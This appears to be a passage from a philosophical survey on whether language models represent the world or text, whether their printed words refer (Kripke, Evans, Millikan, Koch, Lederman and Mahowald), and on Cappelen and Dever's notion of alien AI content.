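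The most likely alternative to the view that a language model's internal states represent the world is that they represent text. The words "Poland" and "Warsaw" are related in text much as the country and the city are related in the world, so a model could succeed by matching either set of relations. Chen and colleagues don't settle which, because they altered only the match with real geography. They also scored answers by whether they were true, but on Williams's view they should have measured how probable the answers were, because both models had learned only to predict text.

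Williams suggests a better test, which uses cases where the structure of the world differs from the structure of the text. Texts probably pair "Australia" with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". An experimenter could adjust a layer's activations to fit either the real capitals or the word pairings more closely, and compare the effects. If fitting the real capitals improves a pre-trained model's predictions of text more than fitting the word pairings does, the model was relying on a match with the world, even though its task was only to predict words.

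A language model may have internal states that match the world even when it produces false text. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, for example, it might represent a country's real capital and then change it to produce the writer's mistake. Fine-tuning for accuracy gives a further reason to expect states that match the world, because the model's task then includes getting the facts right.

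Shared structure can help to ground content if the system exploits it, and interventions are the right way to find out whether it does. But the experimenter must first decide whether "Canberra" counts as a success because it is true, because it is probable or because raters would approve of it. That decision has to come from a theory of function, not from changing activations, so the experiments don't avoid the dispute over whether training or deployment determines function. The experiments also can't easily show whether a state represents the facts or people's beliefs, because the two have almost the same structure except where many people are wrong. Common misconceptions would therefore be the most informative cases to test.

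### What the printed words mean

The printed sentence "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" might still mean what it would in an encyclopedia, even if W were about nothing. Grindrod argues that philosophers have applied the wrong theories here, by asking whether models meet the conditions for *mental* content rather than whether they use *words* meaningfully.

Intentions seem to be the main obstacle. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if their producer has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them. Kripke's theory of names has a similar requirement. On his account, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because each speaker got the name from an earlier one, in a chain that goes back to the man himself. But each speaker must also intend to refer to the same person as the earlier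 speaker did. Otherwise someone who named his dog after Castro would refer to the Cuban leader whenever he called the dog.

Grindrod uses two theories that don't require such an intention each time. Gareth Evans distinguished the *producers* of a naming practice, who know the person and keep the practice going, from people who only pick up the name. A clerk who has read a woman's name on a form can refer to her, but only because people who know her use the name. On this account, language models can use names meaningfully but can't be producers. Millikan's theory explains a word's meaning by its history, in which people keep reproducing the word because of what it does for speakers and hearers. On both theories, speakers rely on a language that already has meaning, and Grindrod holds that a model can do the same.

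Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, stays closer to Kripke. He argues that successful reference requires less demanding intentions than critics suppose, and that training connects a model's names to the chains that run through its training text. He extends the argument to many general terms. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), calls this strategy needlessly controversial and proposes an alternative inspired by J. L. Austin. Koch rejects that alternative in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025).

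*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training breaks the chains of use that connect names to their bearers. Training uses internet posts only as data about sequences of words, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books say. The essay bases meaning on the designers' intentions instead. In its example, a father and son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account and get automatic messages from their bank that begin "Message for SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank is thinking of either man, but each message refers to one of them because of how people set up the system. Similarly, the essay argues, a chatbot's sentences can be true or false because its designers built it to produce true ones.

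The comparison with counting is unfair to Koch. Counting occurrences of "and" loses every connection between a name and its bearer, but training preserves much of the information about which names go with which descriptions and deeds. If people in the training text had used "Aristotle" for someone else, the model would use it differently. Whether that is enough for a chain depends on whether a chain needs intentions at every link. The essay's own example of the bank's messages suggests that it doesn't, which gives Koch some support.

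*Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) presents a harder case for every view on which models inherit their words' meanings. Lederman and Mahowald first defend the idea that models are like photocopiers or printing presses, and that even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human text behind it. But a model can introduce a new name for a new thing. Suppose a chatbot writes a program, calls it "Heron" and keeps using that name. Nobody has used "Heron" for this program before, so there is no earlier reference to inherit. In Evans's terms, the chatbot looks like a producer. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that such cases would make sense if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. A defender of design intentions could reply that the bank's computer also gives each new customer an account number that no employee chose,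 and the number still refers to an account.

### Contents that people may be unable to express

All these views of W use ordinary human categories, such as cities, words and opinions. But a model's training differs so much from a person's education that some of its states may fit no human category. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, call the contents of such states *alien*. They imagine a community where people have started to die younger. An AI system sifts through data such as medical records, weather reports and traffic data, and picks out a factor shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a known parasite, but it might also cut across categories such as disease and violence, so that no word or phrase in any human language expresses it.

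In this case people at least know what *kind* of content to look for, since the system is sorting things into those that have the factor and those that don't. In Cappelen and Dever's other example, people don't know even that. An AI that makes maps is free to improve its own methods, and it gradually adopts stranger projections, mixes spatial with political relations, and uses symbols that mean something only in combination, until nobody can recognise the result as a map. A system that prints English could also have alien content, because it might use English words to express something else.

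Cappelen and Dever describe two ways to deal with AI content that humans lack. *Bridging* means finding a human content that plays a similar role, as a verbal description of a painting conveys part of what the painting shows. *Integration* means acquiring the alien content oneself. For example, people could introduce a word, "gloobish", for a feature that makes a data-mining system flash a red light. If "gloobish" just means *has the feature that makes the red light flash*, they have learned nothing about the feature. They need the word to mean the feature itself, as someone who knows no chemistry can use "uranium" to mean uranium by relying on experts. Cappelen and Dever aren't sure that people can rely on an AI in this way, since doing so may involve treating it as having knowledge.

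Cappelen and Dever require a theory of alien content to explain why the facts it appeals to could do what contents do. This is their answer to the worry that if contents can be this strange, anything could have them. In their paper, a character named Alex says that a pet rock is saying it's snowing, because for rocks the position of quartz crystals determines meaning. They compare the requirement to one on recessions, which creatures without money could have if their bartering slowed down, but not just because they all needed haircuts.

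The data-mining system could pass this kind of test even if nobody could ever say what it had found. Researchers could locate the state that responds to the factor, suppress that state, and see whether the system gets worse at predicting who will die young. They could also look for cases where the state occurs and the prediction fails, but they would find it hard to tell whether the state was wrong or they had misunderstood what it was about.
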